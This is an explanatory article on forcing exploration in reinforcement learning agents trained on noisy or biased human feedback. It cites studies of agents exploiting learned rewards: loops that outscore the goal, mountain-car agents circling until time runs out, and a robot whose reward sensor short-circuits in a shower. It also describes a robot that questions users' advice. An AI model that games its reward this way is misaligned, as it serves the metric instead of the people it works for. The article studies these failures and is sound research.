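# Forcing exploration in reinforcement learning agents trained on noisy or biased human feedback

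## Exploration, exploitation and rewards learned from people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In the textbook version, a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, but for many jobs nobody knows how to write that rule. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a household robot that has to learn where its new owners like things put away. The owners know where things belong but would struggle to program it. So researchers let people judge the agent's behaviour, fit a model called the learned reward to the judgements, and use the model's output as the reward. The judgements, called human feedback, may be key presses, good/bad labels or preferences between two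 behaviours.

People judge imperfectly, and only what they have seen. An agent trained on their feedback can therefore settle into behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward but that its teacher never wanted. One possible remedy is to force the agent to try other behaviour.

### A robot in a grid world

A grid world is a floor plan of square cells through which an agent moves one cell at a time. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), grid worlds are among the field's most common test environments because experiments run fast and participants need no special knowledge. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, used a 30-cell grid world in which a person teaches a simulated robot to get from a start cell to a goal cell. The shortest route between the walls takes 19 moves.

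The robot's position is the state. The robot's actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An episode is one attempt to reach the goal. It ends when the robot gets there, and the next one begins at the starting position.

Leave the person out for a moment and let a programmer supply the reward, 1 for the move into the goal and 0 for every other move. The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

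return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route is worth 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15, at the start cell, and a route ten moves longer is worth about 0.05, so the agent prefers the shorter one. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so every route is worth 0 at the start and a good first move has the same value as a bad one.

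The agent is not given these returns in advance, so it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows action a in state s, and revises the estimate with experience.

### Exploiting and exploring

Exploitation means taking the action with the highest current estimate, which is called the greedy choice. Exploration means taking another action to learn about it. An agent that only exploits can get stuck avoiding a good action. If a robot's right move at a junction happens to turn out badly the first time, the move's estimate drops below the others and the robot stops making it, so no later experience corrects the estimate.

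Suppose the robot stands at a junction with estimates of 2 for up, 1 for right, and 0 for both left and down. Under the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, here up. With ε = 0.1 and a random pick among all four moves, it goes up 92.5% of the time and makes each of the other moves 2.5% of the time. Even this small amount of exploration adds up over a 19-move route, where the robot has only about a 23% chance of taking the greedy action at every step.

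Right and down get equal shares here, although the estimates rate right a good deal higher. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* gives this as the reason for Boltzmann choice, also known as softmax, under which an action's probability rises with its estimated value:

P(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b e^(Q(s,b)/τ)

The sum runs over the available actions b, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. At τ = 1 the robot goes up 61% of the time, right 22%, and left or down 8% each. At τ = 0.5 the share for up rises to 85%, and as τ approaches zero the choice becomes greedy. The rule depends on the size of the gaps between estimates, which is awkward when the estimates come from a learned reward, because the scale of such a reward depends partly on arbitrary details of how it was fitted. Doubling every estimate also raises the share for up at τ = 1 to 85%, though the person's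 opinion has not changed.

Both rules also select actions without regard to how often the agent has tried each one, so some random choices go to actions whose value it has already estimated well.

### Fitting a reward to a person's judgements

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced the simplest way to bring the person back in, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). The person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, which count as +1 and −1 in the grid world. TAMER treats each press as a label on what the agent has just done and fits a model Ĥ(s, a) by supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples.

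After each press, the program moves the model's prediction a fraction of the way towards the value of the press. For example, if the robot turns left at the junction, the model predicted 0 and the person presses −1, then with a step size of 0.2 the prediction for left becomes −0.2. When the person presses nothing, the model stays the same, because the person may be satisfied or may have looked away. The program must also allow for people's delay in reacting. Knox and Stone tested theirs on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car rocks between two hills and acts about every 150 milliseconds. There, the program spread the credit for each press over the moves made 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

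A greedy TAMER agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ and ignores future reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. This would not work with the programmer's reward above. But a person who sees the robot turn the right way can approve at once, having already thought about where the turn leads, so a single press can reflect later consequences that a discounted sum would otherwise have to account for. Knox and Stone noted in 2014 that γ is seldom below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward, whereas projects that learned from human reward had tended to use lower values. A high γ is risky when trainers praise freely, because a loop of mildly approved moves (a positive circuit) can earn more total reward than reaching the goal.

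Good/bad labels require few new methods. The designer can code them as +1 and −1 and fit them the same way as key presses, or train a classifier to predict the probability of "good". Policy shaping instead uses the labels directly to guide the choice of actions, without converting them to a reward.

Preferences take a little more mathematics. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their method adds up the learned reward over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and assumes that the chance of the person preferring the first clip depends on the difference:

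P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. A clip whose total reward is two points higher should win about 88% of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting the reward until the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry reward model canonical, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still builds on what it describes as the standard pipeline.

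*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the fitting procedure optimises the reward for comparing behaviours, but the agent then uses it as a target to maximise. A reward can rank the clips in its training data very well and still be badly wrong about behaviour that none of them showed.

### Noise and bias

Human feedback is flawed even when it is plentiful. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) observe in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* that people make mistakes, often have low standards and get bored. Whether to make an agent explore depends mainly on whether more feedback would correct the flaw.

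Noise is random error that averages out over repeated judgements of the same behaviour. If thirty spectators time the same race with hand-held stopwatches, some will press early and some late, but their average will be close to the true time. In the grid world, a trainer who hits the wrong key one time in ten gives a right move an average score of 0.8 and a wrong move −0.8. A single press may mislead, but after 36 presses on the same move the average is typically within about 0.1 of its true value, and the model ranks the right move above the wrong one.

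Bias is systematic error that remains however many judgements the designer collects. If a grandmother calls every drawing lovely, a hundred more of her verdicts will not show which drawings are good. Similarly, if a trainer in the grid world approves of every move that avoids a wall, the right turn and the wrong turn both score +1, and more feedback from that trainer will not distinguish them.

Preference learning already allows for some noise, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives the lower-reward option some chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% above to about 84% and caps the predicted probability for any comparison at 95%. Neither allowance corrects for bias. If a labeller always prefers the flashier clip, their answers are consistent, and the learned reward will reproduce that preference.

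### The two jobs of exploration

In ordinary reinforcement learning, exploration serves only to show the agent what its actions lead to. A robot, for example, has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn the way there. Human feedback can partly replace this exploration. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, Christiano and colleagues found that an agent training on the real score had trouble learning to overtake, because random driving seldom gets past another car. Human labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent that learned from them did better, though this was a single run. Sometimes exploration is hardly needed for this purpose. The planning program in Knox and Stone's 2014 grid world received the map in advance, so it already knew where each move would take the robot.

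When an agent learns its reward from people, exploration also shows them new behaviour, and their judgements of it can correct the learned reward. The best early evidence that these fresh judgements matter comes from an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The teacher was simulated and compared clips by the true game score without error, so neither noise nor bias can explain the result. The learned reward had captured only part of the true one, and there were no later comparisons to supply the rest. The experiment varied when the comparisons were collected but not how much the agent explored, so it is only indirect evidence that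 exploration helps correct the learned reward.

Feedback from a person can sometimes make an agent explore enough without any random moves. In 2009 Knox and Stone found that greedy choice explored enough in both of their tasks. Each time the trainer disapproves of a move, the update rule lowers that move's predicted reward, until another move has the highest prediction and the agent tries it instead. If the trainer approves of a move, however, the agent keeps choosing it, even if a better one exists. Knox and Stone therefore say that an agent needs something other than greedy choice when there are actions that the trainer does not know about or cannot value.

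Their Tetris results are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. Nine human trainers brought their agents to an average of about 66 cleared lines per game by the third game, much faster than programs that learned from the game's own score. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could teach the agent to play any better. The best programs, which searched directly for good policies, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Perhaps some exploration would have shown the trainers moves worth rewarding. This remains untested because the experiment compared TAMER only with programs that learned without a trainer, not with a TAMER agent that explored.

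Exploration can help correct a learned reward only while people are still giving feedback. If a designer collects feedback once, fits the reward and freezes it, exploration may still lead the agent to behaviour with a higher learned reward. But if the learned reward is wrong about that behaviour, nobody will correct it, and a more thorough search may only lead the agent to the error sooner. Live feedback does not guarantee a correction either. The person has to see the new behaviour and judge it more accurately than the reward model did, and the agent has to act on the revised reward. That last step can also fail. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the setting that keeps their robots' actions partly random because their training algorithm could explore too little while the learned reward was changing.

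Forced exploration is exploration that a rule or the design of the learner imposes when the agent would otherwise keep exploiting. It takes time, and the agent often behaves less well while it lasts. A rise in the learned reward cannot show that the exploration was worthwhile, because the learned reward may itself be wrong. The test has to be task performance, meaning how well the agent does what the teacher wants, measured independently of the learned reward. In the Tetris experiments, that measure was the number of lines cleared, which the agent never received as a reward. The question is when forcing an agent to explore improves its task performance.

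## Deciding whether exploration can correct the errors in the feedback

Before forcing an agent to explore, a designer needs to know whether the errors in the feedback are mainly noise or bias, and whether new judgements still change the learned reward.

### How a false label persists

Suppose a teacher labels moves good or bad, but randomly mislabels one good move 30% of the time. If a greedy agent's first label for that move is "bad", it drops the move. As long as the teacher labels some mediocre alternative good, the agent never tries the dropped move again, so it never receives another label for it.

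The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the teacher accidentally calls a bad move good, the greedy agent repeats the move and receives more labels for it, most of them correct. So when the errors are noise, an agent needs forced exploration mainly to retry good moves that the teacher mistakenly called bad.

Now suppose that a rule makes the agent retry the good move until it has five labels, and that it goes by the majority. The majority is wrong if three or more of the labels are wrong:

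P(majority of 5 wrong) = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16.3%

With 25 labels the figure falls to about 1.7%, but collecting that many can take a long time. An ε-greedy agent that makes the move on 2.5% of its visits needs an average of 160 visits to get four more labels and 960 to get 24 more, even if the teacher labels every attempt.

If the teacher is instead wrong about this move 70% of the time, the agent has a 30% chance of the right answer after one label. Taking the majority of five labels lowers that chance to 16.3%, and taking the majority of 25 lowers it to about 1.7%, so exploring the move more makes the agent more likely to settle on the wrong answer.

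These figures assume that each label is independent, which depends on whom the designer asks. Suppose the 30% error rate arises because three in ten teachers misunderstand the task. If the designer asks 25 teachers picked at random, the misunderstanding acts as noise, and the majority is wrong about 1.7% of the time, as before. But if the designer asks one randomly chosen teacher 25 times, the misunderstanding acts as bias, and there is a 30% chance that all 25 labels are wrong.

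An error rate below 50% on the good move is not always enough, either. Suppose a label of "good" counts as +1 and a label of "bad" as −1. If 30% of the labels on the good move are wrong, they average 0.4. If the teacher calls a worse move good 80% of the time, its labels average 0.6, and the agent prefers that move however many labels it collects on both.

### Four cases

Feedback errors can be noise or bias, and the reward can be live or frozen, which gives four cases. The claims about what exploration can do in each case come from the definitions, not from an experiment that compared the four.

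If the errors are random noise and the agent keeps receiving new feedback as it trains, exploration can correct them. The designer's remaining problem is the resources that repeated attempts require.

If the errors are noise but the reward is frozen, they no longer average out, and the agent can't distinguish them from bias. The more widely it explores, the more likely it is to encounter one. Suppose there are many bad behaviours, each with a single label that has a 30% chance of being wrong. An agent that tries three of them has about a 66% chance of encountering at least one false "good", and an agent that tries ten has about a 97% chance. Exploration needs to happen before the reward is frozen, while repeated judgements can still remove the errors.

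Exploration is most likely to disappoint when the feedback is biased and the reward is live, because the new labels the agent collects repeat the old mistake. It can still help if it changes what the teacher knows or is judging, for example by showing the teacher a consequence they had not expected or by taking the agent into situations that the teacher judges accurately.

If the feedback is biased and the reward is frozen, exploration cannot correct the errors in the feedback. The designer has to either get information from another source or limit how hard the agent pursues the reward.

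### Measuring noise

A designer can estimate noise by asking for the same judgement twice. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) did this in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* with 90 online crowdworkers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers rated each clip good or bad (binary feedback), and the other half rated it from 0 to 10 (scalar feedback). Everyone rated 200 clips without being told that the second hundred repeated the first.

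On average, workers who gave binary feedback repeated their own label 76.3% of the time. Those who gave numeric ratings repeated the exact number 25.2% of the time, came within one point 58.2% of the time, and came within two points 77.7% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Someone who labelled clips at random, half good and half bad, would match their earlier label half the time, and someone who picked numbers at random would come within two points of their earlier rating about 40% of the time.

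An agreement figure can be turned into a rough error rate. Suppose that a worker has a usual label for each clip and departs from it with probability e. Two labels then agree if the worker departs from the usual label both times or neither time:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For 76.3% agreement, e is about 14%. At that rate, the majority of five labels would differ from the worker's usual label only about 2% of the time, so a few repeats would remove most of the noise in a task this simple.

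But e = 86% gives the same agreement. Likewise, the teacher who is wrong 30% of the time and the teacher who is wrong 70% of the time both agree with themselves 58% of the time. Repeating a query can therefore measure how consistent a teacher is, but not whether the teacher's usual label is right.

Repeated labels can also mislead if the teacher's standards shift between them. After correcting for multiple tests, Yu and colleagues found that 15 of the 45 workers who gave binary feedback, and 27 of the 45 who gave numerical ratings, rated two identical sets of clips significantly differently. The shift in a worker's average rating, which they call "bias", is a change in that person's standard over half an hour, not a measured error. A designer who collects all the labels for one move early and all the labels for the other late may mistake this drift for a difference between the moves.

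### Measuring bias

To estimate bias, a designer needs some behaviours whose quality is known independently of the teacher, perhaps because a sensor records whether the robot pressed the button or an expert has examined the result carefully. The designer collects several judgements of each behaviour to average out the noise, then compares the average with the trusted outcome. If the teacher labels a move bad 17 times out of 25 and the move reliably leads to the goal, the estimated error rate is 68%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is strong enough evidence to stop collecting the same labels and look for the cause.

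The comparison should cover each kind of situation separately. A teacher who is right 90% of the time overall may be wrong about every move near a wall, and an agent that spends its time near walls will learn mostly from the errors. A correlation across all the judgements is a weaker check. Yu and colleagues calculated rank correlations between their workers' ratings and values that a program had learned from an objective reward, and found no significant difference between binary and scalar feedback. But noise lowers a rank correlation just as bias does, and rating everything two points too high doesn't change it.

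Some bias comes from mistaken beliefs about the environment. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them students. Participants helped plan a route for a cartoon elf across a grid to a cookie, avoiding holes along the way. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The participants then chose between pairs of routes, corrected routes by dragging points, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to replan.

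The instructions changed people's beliefs about the danger, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. The instructions' effect through beliefs was about 0.59 standard deviations on maps that looked grassy and 0.33 on maps that looked icy. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from preferences to corrections may not remove this bias. However, the instructions were blunt and also affected feedback in ways that the measured beliefs did not explain. Some participants may simply have given the feedback they thought was expected.

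A learner that takes such feedback at face value could infer that people like long routes, when they actually think the short one is dangerous. Asking them again would not help. Letting them watch the agent take the short route might help, but the trial did not test this, because participants never saw the elf move. Shaheen and colleagues also point out that a cautious person may stop the agent before it attempts the move that would have changed their mind.

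### When exploration alone cannot reveal the truth

Without a trusted outcome, there is a mathematical limit on what any agent can achieve. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward in each state may differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the paper's basic model, the observed reward in a given state never changes, so the errors are pure bias and revisiting a state adds no information about its reward.

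"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with an ideal agent that knows the environment. Its impossibility result assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the true reward could be any function of the state, and that the corruption could take any form. Under those assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

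The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. Suppose a robot observes 0.9 in the shower and 0.4 in the kitchen. In one world both readings are correct. In the mirror world the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, and the sensor is faulty in both rooms. The robot cannot learn which world it is in by moving between the rooms. If it stays in the shower, it has no regret in the first world and a regret of 0.5 per step in the mirror world, and the reverse is true if it stays in the kitchen. If it chooses a room by coin toss at every step, its average regret is 0.25 per step in both worlds, which is half the worst case.

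Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the observed reward gives no information about the true one if it can be corrupted in any way. Their next result is more troubling because it holds even when the problem is much easier. They constructed a class of environments in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more. An agent that maximises the observed reward still has nearly the worst possible regret in the long run, and so does a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Even after visiting every state, each agent settles on the state that looks best, and that state is the worst one in some environment consistent with everything the agent has observed.

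Information gathered elsewhere can show whether a state's observed reward is correct. The robot might, for example, ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from somewhere known to be free of corruption or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could be corrupt. With q = 1, three places are enough, because at least two of the readings will agree on the true reward.

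Exploration is useful again under these conditions, because the agent has to reach the places where it can check its rewards. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has made every check, which takes a finite time on average. But the upper bound on that time grows exponentially with the distance between states, so it can't be used to estimate how long a real robot would need.

The majority vote also works better when the error depends on where the agent is, as with a sensor that fails in the shower. A teacher who is wrong about showers will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is when it asks, so the vote won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken human evaluations probably call for different assumptions. To outvote a biased teacher, a designer needs other people or instruments whose mistakes have different causes.

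If no such information is available, the agent can at least maximise the observed reward less strictly. A quantilising agent first explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays in it. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is as forgiving as the one described above, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

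Everitt and colleagues compared quantilising agents with ordinary exploration in a 25-cell grid world. One corrupt cell had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal cells had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal cells, an ε-greedy agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01 after a million steps. Softmax exploration raised the true reward only to 0.11. Quantilising agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, although individual runs varied widely. With a single goal cell, their average fell to between 0.05 and 0.38.

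The ε-greedy agent failed despite its random moves because the corrupt cell gave the highest observed reward. The quantilising agent did better by not exploiting the top value, without finding out which cell was corrupt. These experiments used no human feedback, and the only error was a bias built into the grid.

### Checking feedback against a correct task reward

Sometimes the designer can write a reward that is correct but too sparse to learn from quickly, such as 100 points for finishing the job and almost nothing before that. The designer can then add human feedback to speed up learning, and the reward can expose mistakes in the feedback. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) uses this idea in an algorithm called REPaIR ("Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources").

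REPaIR waits until the end of each episode and adds up the task reward. For every combination of state, action and feedback that occurred in the episode, it keeps the highest episode total seen so far, R_max. It then places that total on a scale from 0 to 1, where the lowest and highest values of R_max recorded for any combination mark the ends:

x = (R_max − lowest R_max) / (highest R_max − lowest R_max)

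The trust in a piece of feedback is x if the feedback is positive and 1 − x if it is negative. REPaIR keeps the feedback if the trust is at or above an upper threshold, and inverts it (for example, from "bad" to "good") if the trust is at or below a lower threshold. It discards anything in between.

Suppose the recorded totals run from −10 to 94, and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.85. A move that the teacher called bad appears in the episode that scored 94. Then x = 1, the trust in the label is 0, and REPaIR changes the label to good. Another move, which the teacher called good, has a best episode score of 42. The trust in that label is 0.5, so REPaIR discards it.

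REPaIR depends on exploration because it can correct a false "bad" label only after the agent has tried the move anyway. If the agent obeys the label and never makes the move again, the move cannot appear in a successful episode, so R_max stays low and trust in the label stays high. In the experiments, the softmax rule of the underlying learner usually made the agent try such moves.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated bin-filling task. The agent had to put four of sixteen objects in one bin and two in another, placing or removing one at a time, and then end the task. It earned 100 points for ending the task correctly, lost 10 for ending it wrongly, and lost 1 for every other action. A simulated teacher labelled each action. The teacher was correct in a randomly chosen share of states, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, and wrong in the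 rest. Because the errors depended on the state, asking again in the same state would have produced the same wrong answer, so the experiment tested bias rather than noise.

The researchers added REPaIR to three existing methods: TAMER-P, TAMER-W and policy shaping. TAMER-P follows a model of the teacher's feedback with some probability and otherwise follows the task reward. TAMER-W adds the predicted feedback, multiplied by a weight, to the estimated value of each action. Each of the three methods has a setting for how far to trust the teacher. The researchers ran each method without REPaIR at ten settings, while the versions with REPaIR always started at 0.8. Each result was the total task reward over all of training, averaged over 30 trials of 100 episodes for each type of teacher.

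The table shows how many of the ten plain settings the version with REPaIR significantly beat, then how many significantly beat it. The remaining settings showed no significant difference.

| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
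| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues summarise these results by saying that REPaIR matched or improved performance at 83.33% of feedback-quality levels for TAMER-P and TAMER-W each, and at 100% for policy shaping. They tested only six levels, so 83.33% means five of the six. They counted a level as a success if REPaIR matched or beat more than half of the plain settings, which is a lenient standard. With TAMER-P at 60% and 80% correct feedback, REPaIR beat none of the ten settings and lost to four, but both levels counted as successes.

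REPaIR helped most clearly when most of the feedback was wrong, but mainly by protecting the agent from harm. Even with REPaIR, none of the three methods outperformed an agent that ignored the teacher until at least 60% of states had correct feedback, and TAMER-P needed 80%. When the feedback was perfect, REPaIR usually made both TAMER methods worse.

This may be partly because REPaIR credits every move in a successful episode for the success. If the agent puts one object too many in a bin, takes it out again and then finishes, it scores 92 instead of 94. On the scale used above, a correct "bad" label on the wasted move gets a trust of about 0.02, and REPaIR inverts the label.

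The researchers also tried REPaIR on a real robot arm learning to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system, and the arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of the cup. Policy shaping with REPaIR had the highest average score, but with five runs of each method the differences were not significant (p = 0.44). No human teacher took part in either experiment.

REPaIR needs a correct task reward. This was easy to arrange in the grasping task, because a gripper that closes completely has missed the cup. When the only reward is learned from the feedback, there is no independent check on that feedback, because a biased teacher's labels would tend to agree with a reward fitted to them.

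### A robot that questions its user

Accurate information about outcomes can also give a robot grounds to disagree with a person who is still teaching it. Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, studied this with 20 people, most of whom had little or no experience with robots. The participants helped a robot arm sort objects into two boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which the robot could sense and the people could not. The objects also came in two colours unrelated to their weight, so it was natural to guess that colour was the rule. After each object, the robot and the person both learned whether it had gone into the right box.

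Most people knew the general steps of sorting (fetch the object, pick it up, carry it to a box), and their advice on those steps was useful. Their advice about which box to use was close to worthless. Someone who sorted strictly by colour would be right about half the time for both heavy and light objects, so a majority vote over any number of suggestions would not identify the correct box.

The robot kept two sets of estimates, one learned from the task reward and one from the person's advice and feedback. It followed the first set with probability β, called its self-confidence. When a suggestion contradicted its own estimates, the robot also questioned it with probability β, displaying a message that proposed a different action. The person could accept the proposal or insist on the original suggestion. β was 0 for the first seven episodes and then rose in steps of 0.2 to a maximum of 1.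 The name "self-confidence" is a little misleading, because Koert and colleagues chose this schedule by hand to suit the task, and β did not measure how good the robot's estimates were.

In simulations, random advice about the boxes slowed learning, but self-confidence more than made up for this. The simulated users accepted every correction, but only eight of the 20 real users did. Six refused more than 60% of the robot's proposals, and one refused them all. Several wanted the robot to explain itself, and one complained, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me". Koert and colleagues suggest that exploration may have added to the distrust, because as β rose the robot also began to try actions that could look random to users.

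Still, the robot learned faster with people than without them. It typically reached the maximum reward after 12 episodes when users could suggest actions, after 11 when they could only veto and rate actions, and after 16.5 when it learned alone. It is unclear how much of this improvement was due to self-confidence, because every group of users taught a robot that had it, and the useful advice about fetching and carrying would have sped up learning anyway. The researchers also measured the learned policy in simulation, where nobody could overrule it. In actual use, a person who kept insisting on the wrong box could still make the robot sort objects incorrectly after it had learned the right rule.

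## Recognising an agent that exploits errors in its learned reward

An agent exploits errors in its learned reward when it earns a high reward for doing the task badly. A designer can look for four signs of this during training.

### Signs to check during training

The clearest sign is that the learned reward rises while task performance falls. The designer can measure task performance by the time the robot takes to reach the goal, or by a person's verdict on whole episodes picked at random. The learned reward is harder to track because the model keeps changing while people are still giving feedback, so scores from different weeks may be on different scales. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled their learned reward to have a mean of zero and a constant spread, which could hide a steady rise. The designer can avoid both problems by scoring early and late behaviour with the same saved copy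 of the model, before any rescaling.

Next, the designer can check whether the agent keeps returning to the same states within an episode. The shortest route through the 30-cell grid world never visits a cell twice, so every return wastes moves. A program can detect such repetition, but sometimes the teacher wants it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do one backflip after another, and a count of repeated states might have flagged that success as a failure.

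The third sign is that episodes run to their time limit. If an agent circles short of the goal, only the limit ends the episode. An untrained agent also runs out of time, so this suggests exploitation when the agent used to finish and no longer does.

Finally, the teacher may punish the agent more. In Knox and Stone's grid world, everyone who trained a robot with γ = 0 gave it more reward than punishment, while most people who trained a robot with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave it more punishment than reward. One trainer, whose robot had γ = 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." This is the weakest of the four signs because the experiment compared different groups of trainers and did not show that any one trainer punished more as a loop developed.

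All four signs can appear for two reasons. The learned reward may rate circling above finishing, or the agent may not have discovered how much finishing is worth. To tell which, the designer can use the learned reward and the agent's discount factor to calculate the return of the loop and of a good attempt at the task, perhaps a human demonstration. If the loop scores higher, the reward is wrong, and a more thorough search will only lead the agent back to the loop. If the good attempt scores higher, the agent has missed it, and exploration may help. The comparison is only reliable if the teacher has judged behaviour like the good attempt, since otherwise its score is extrapolated from feedback on other behaviour.

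### How a loop can outscore the goal

A positive circuit is a repeatable loop of states and actions whose total learned reward is positive. Suppose a robot stands one cell short of its goal. Its trainer approved every step towards the goal, including the last, so each earns 1. The trainer gave no feedback when the robot stepped away, so a step back earns 0. Entering the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back and then forward also earns 1, but it returns the robot to where it started, so the robot can repeat the loop and earn an average of 0.5 per move.

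With γ = 1, a point earned later counts as much as a point earned now, so every lap adds a full point to the return. Raising the goal reward to 1,000 doesn't solve the problem, because 1,001 laps would be worth more. Without a time limit, the loop's return is infinite, so no finite goal reward can match it.

With γ below 1, later laps count for less and the loop's return is finite, but it can still be large. A steady reward of 0.5 per step is worth

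0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this comes to 50, which may be more than the agent can earn on any route to the goal.

The robot one cell short of the goal has to step back before it can collect its first point, so its loop is worth slightly less:

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

The loop is worth about 0.7 at a discount factor of γ = 0.5, 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. The robot enters the goal only if the goal is worth more. If the last step into the goal earns 1, like the others, the robot prefers the loop once γ exceeds about 0.62. If the trainer made that last step worth 10, the robot would prefer the loop only when γ exceeded about 0.95.

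The trainer could also break the loop by punishing the step back as strongly as they reward the step forward, because a lap would then earn nothing. But they would have to do this for every loop the agent might find, and Knox and Stone suspect that this would feel very unnatural to people.

Knox and Stone have some evidence that people tend to reward agents more than they punish them. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone also reviewed the records of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Of these, 45 had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

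### Nineteen frozen rewards in mountain car

To see what agents would do with such feedback, Knox and Stone fitted a separate reward model to the recorded feedback of each of the 19 people who had taught TAMER agents to drive the mountain car. They froze each model and had a new agent learn from it for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. An episode ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps, so the worst possible result was 400 steps in every episode.

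All 19 models led to that worst possible result over the last 500 episodes with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each one repeated roughly the same circuit until its time ran out.

With all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but its driving got worse. The loops scored higher than good driving, so the problem was the objective rather than how well the agents optimised it.

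The learning curves at γ = 1 show how this can mislead a designer. The agents drove well at first, for a period that varied between models, then quickly dropped to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top. This is reward over-optimisation, in which further training against a fixed reward raises the agent's score on that reward but worsens its performance on the task. A designer who tested the car only early in training would have missed the failure.

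Exploration did not prevent the collapse. The agents initially acted at random on 10% of steps, and this share shrank slightly after every episode, but nobody was there to judge what they tried. The experiment did not vary the amount of exploration, so it can't show whether less exploration would have delayed the collapse.

Another limitation of the experiment is that the 19 people had been training agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback if they had watched an agent drive in circles.

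### Live trainers in the grid world

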